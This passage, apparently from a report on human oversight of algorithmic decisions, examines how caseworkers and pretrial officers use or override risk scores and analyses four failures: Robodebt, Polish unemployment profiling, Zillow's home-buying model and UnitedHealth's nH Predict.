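Transcripts probably understate a score's influence, because a worker can change her mind without saying so or be influenced before the score appears. Douglas County's workers often tried to guess the score in advance, and one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". In the Colombian bank trial, most of the score's effect came while committees were still waiting for it. If caseworkers also read a family's history more carefully because a score was coming, the transcript would show a good discussion and no change of mind.

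The reasons workers gave are also uncertain evidence. A worker who has already decided to drop a report may cite the tool's reliance on old records as a convenient defence, even if she decided for another reason.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, and took this as confirmation that scores rarely led workers to reconsider. But scores can influence decisions usefully even when the association is weak, as Grimon and Mills's trial suggests. The transcripts cannot show whether that happened here, because the researchers did not follow what happened to the children.

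The workers knew researchers were filming them, and their habits may have changed since, because the tool was new at the time. The recordings are better evidence of how workers directed their attention. They checked the tool's reasoning only when it disagreed with them, so they had little chance of noticing a mistake that they and the tool had both made.

### Why pretrial officers change scores

Douglas County's scores came directly from databases, so workers could dispute them but not change them. In Virginia, officers who prepare cases for bail hearings collect some of the facts that go into the score, which gives them more ways to influence it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people in and around such pretrial services across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions.

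A Virginia officer usually interviews the defendant in jail and adds up the points. A state grid then turns the risk level and the type of charge into a recommendation to release or detain. If the officer disagrees, she can record a different recommendation and explain it to the judge in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations.

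Officers gave Riley several reasons for overriding:

- Some had a wider idea of safety than the tool's designers. The tool predicts missed hearings and new arrests, but one officer would not recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user because she feared he would die.
- Some distrusted a low score that rested on little information, such as that of a man accused of arson who had no criminal record.
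- Some worried about how a release would look. One never recommended bail for people accused of sexual offences against children, even though many had no record.
- Some feared blame. One officer opposed release in rape cases so that the responsibility would fall on the judge: "let the judge override me".

The last two reasons have little to do with the tool's accuracy, and they match McLaughlin and Spiess's theory of blame. Fear of blame can also build up when several officials handle a case in turn. If the officer recommends detention to protect herself and the judge hesitates to contradict her, the defendant stays in jail even though neither thinks he is dangerous.

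Officers also changed results without a formal override. The tool gives points for unemployment and for a history of drug abuse, and both leave room for interpretation. In one office, an officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague required 30 and did not count odd jobs. Another officer said that when a defendant was near the border between release and detention, he would "play with" these answers to see whether the recommendation changed. Officers could also leave the recommendation unchanged but describe the defendant to the judge in a way that undermined it, which did not count towards the 15%.

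Suppose an officer handles 200 cases. She formally overrides the tool in 30, alters its recommendation in 20 others by changing a doubtful answer, and writes a discouraging note in another 25. Her official override rate is 15%, just within the limit, but she has tried to influence 75 cases, or 37.5%. A researcher with the agency's data would mistake the 20 altered recommendations for the tool's own.

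Riley classifies overrides by whether a rule provides for them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule. A strict limit on formal overrides may push officers towards overrides that leave no record. Kentucky prevents some of this by calculating scores in state-run call centres with a tool that needs no interview. But its officers also write reports on defendants, which give them another way to persuade a judge.

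Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and why people adopt it, but not how common it is. Riley began with places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations and relied on people who agreed to talk. Some of the officers followed the tool strictly, and one thought that nobody should ever override it. The interviews also don't show whether the officers' changes made decisions better or worse.

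### Four arrangements that failed

The four cases here became well known because they failed, so they can show how review breaks down but not how often any arrangement fails. In Australia, nobody reviewed the algorithm's results before they took effect. In Poland and at the American company Zillow, staff seem to have lacked the time or authority to change the results. At the insurer UnitedHealth, according to journalists, targets gave staff a reason not to change them.

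#### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits to people who reported their earnings every fortnight. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the department compared these reports with tax office records of annual pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than what she had reported for a fortnight, the system treated her as having under-reported, and she had to prove otherwise or repay part of her benefits.

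Suppose a cleaner earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She has no work in the other half, when she claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. Her annual pay of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

A member of staff could have seen the mistake by looking at the recipient's payslips. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these benefits, says the scheme had included a manual process. But the online version that followed had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the Royal Commission, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The department left recipients to do the checking, and some had to find evidence of their earnings from as far back as 2010.

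The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission found that the averaging broke social security law, was often inaccurate and caused suffering. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

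In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the report's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The scheme's history suggests that this would not have been enough. After public criticism in early 2017, the minister had staff carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but he kept the averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the scheme, but found that he also wanted to repair its reputation. Officers needed the power to reject an average as evidence, because one who only confirmed that the cleaner's $26,000 came to $1,000 a fortnight would still have approved a false debt.

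The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an outside body that heard appeals against the department's decisions, did have that power. In 2016 and 2017 it overturned several debts based on averaging, and in March 2017 it held that an average was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, and the scheme continued until late 2019. Reviewing single cases can help the people who appeal without stopping the error for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the agency alert its senior officials to tribunal cases with wider legal significance, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

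The department's head also failed to engage with concerns raised by a whistle-blower and an employee, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. Officials in another department had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging was unlawful. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, nevertheless concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, after officials misled his office.

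In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the remaining four of corrupt conduct. Review by individual officers would have done little to stop managers who were hiding the legal problem.

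#### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that Polish job centres adopted a profiling system in 2014, when they were trying to become more efficient after the financial crisis. The system sorted unemployed people into three categories by their readiness to work, where they lived, any disabilities and other data. The category determined what help they could get, such as training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*.

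The system put about a third of the unemployed into a category for people without "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that this excluded them from most programmes and that they had no right of appeal. The government had not published the system's sorting rules, so someone in this category could not easily find out which of her answers had put her there.

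Job-centre staff could change the category, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The system may have been nearly always right, but staff also had little time to question a result and reason to worry about what their supervisors would think. Green criticises this kind of oversight, in which an official is formally responsible for a decision she seldom makes.

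The official rate probably misses some changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in many job centres the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others it was only one part of the assessment, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. Suppose a man wants a training course that his category rules out. A sympathetic clerk could ask him again how far he is willing to travel for work, and enter the answer that moves him into another category. Like the Virginia officers, she would have changed the result without recording an override. Such discretion helps people who know what to ask for or who happen to meet a sympathetic clerk.

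Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set out the rules on personal data in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. The government later decided to scrap the system. The ruling concerned the legal basis for using the data, so it did not establish how many people the system had misclassified.

#### Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell them. A model estimated what each home would sell for, and pricing analysts could adjust the estimate before the company made an offer.

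In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reported writing down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that Zillow had been trying to buy homes faster, and that managers had restricted the analysts' freedom to change the model's prices. The account of the analysts' role comes from journalists and their sources, not from an official inquiry.

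The analysts mattered because homeowners know things about their houses that buyers don't. Suppose 100 houses look identical in the records. Half are worth $420,000, and the other half have damp cellars and are worth $380,000. A model that values all of them at $400,000 is right on average. But if the company offers $400,000 for each, only the owners with damp cellars will accept, and it will lose $20,000 on every house it buys. An analyst who notices the damp in a photograph can lower the offer, if she is allowed to. Limiting her changes to save time stops the company from using her knowledge in the cases where the seller has information that the model lacks.

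Analysts could not have prevented all the losses, however. Zillow had to predict prices several months ahead in an unusual market, and people are not obviously better at that than models.

#### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells private Medicare plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The model compared each patient with similar past patients. The company says the model only guided planning, and that doctors decided whether to stop paying, using Medicare's criteria.

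In 2023 the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in *STAT*, a health news outlet, that naviHealth had set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the model predicted, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to a case manager's average, she could give one patient five extra days only by shortening other patients' stays. Employees told the journalists that they risked discipline if they missed the target.

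Such a case manager may have the time and formal authority to disagree with the model, and may know that a patient cannot yet climb the stairs to her flat. The target still gives her a reason to ignore this when she decides. Her agreement with the model would then not be evidence that it is accurate. A law such as California's SB 1120, which allows only clinicians to refuse care, does not by itself prevent this, because an insurer can set targets for clinicians too.

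The majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined UnitedHealth and two other insurers in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). They found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures are strong evidence that refusals rose, but weaker evidence about nH Predict's role. They cover requests for approval before care begins, whereas the model estimated how long care should last, and UnitedHealth changed other procedures in the same period.

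Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were overturned. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, about 18 of them successful, and the other 9,980 refusals would go unexamined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 90%. But if even a tenth of the unexamined refusals were wrong, almost 1,000 people would have gone without care they were entitled to.

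In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The families argue that the insurer promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions, but that the model in effect made them. The judge did not decide whether that was true. To decide it, a court would need to know how often doctors departed from the predicted date and what happened to the staff who did, as well as who signed each refusal.
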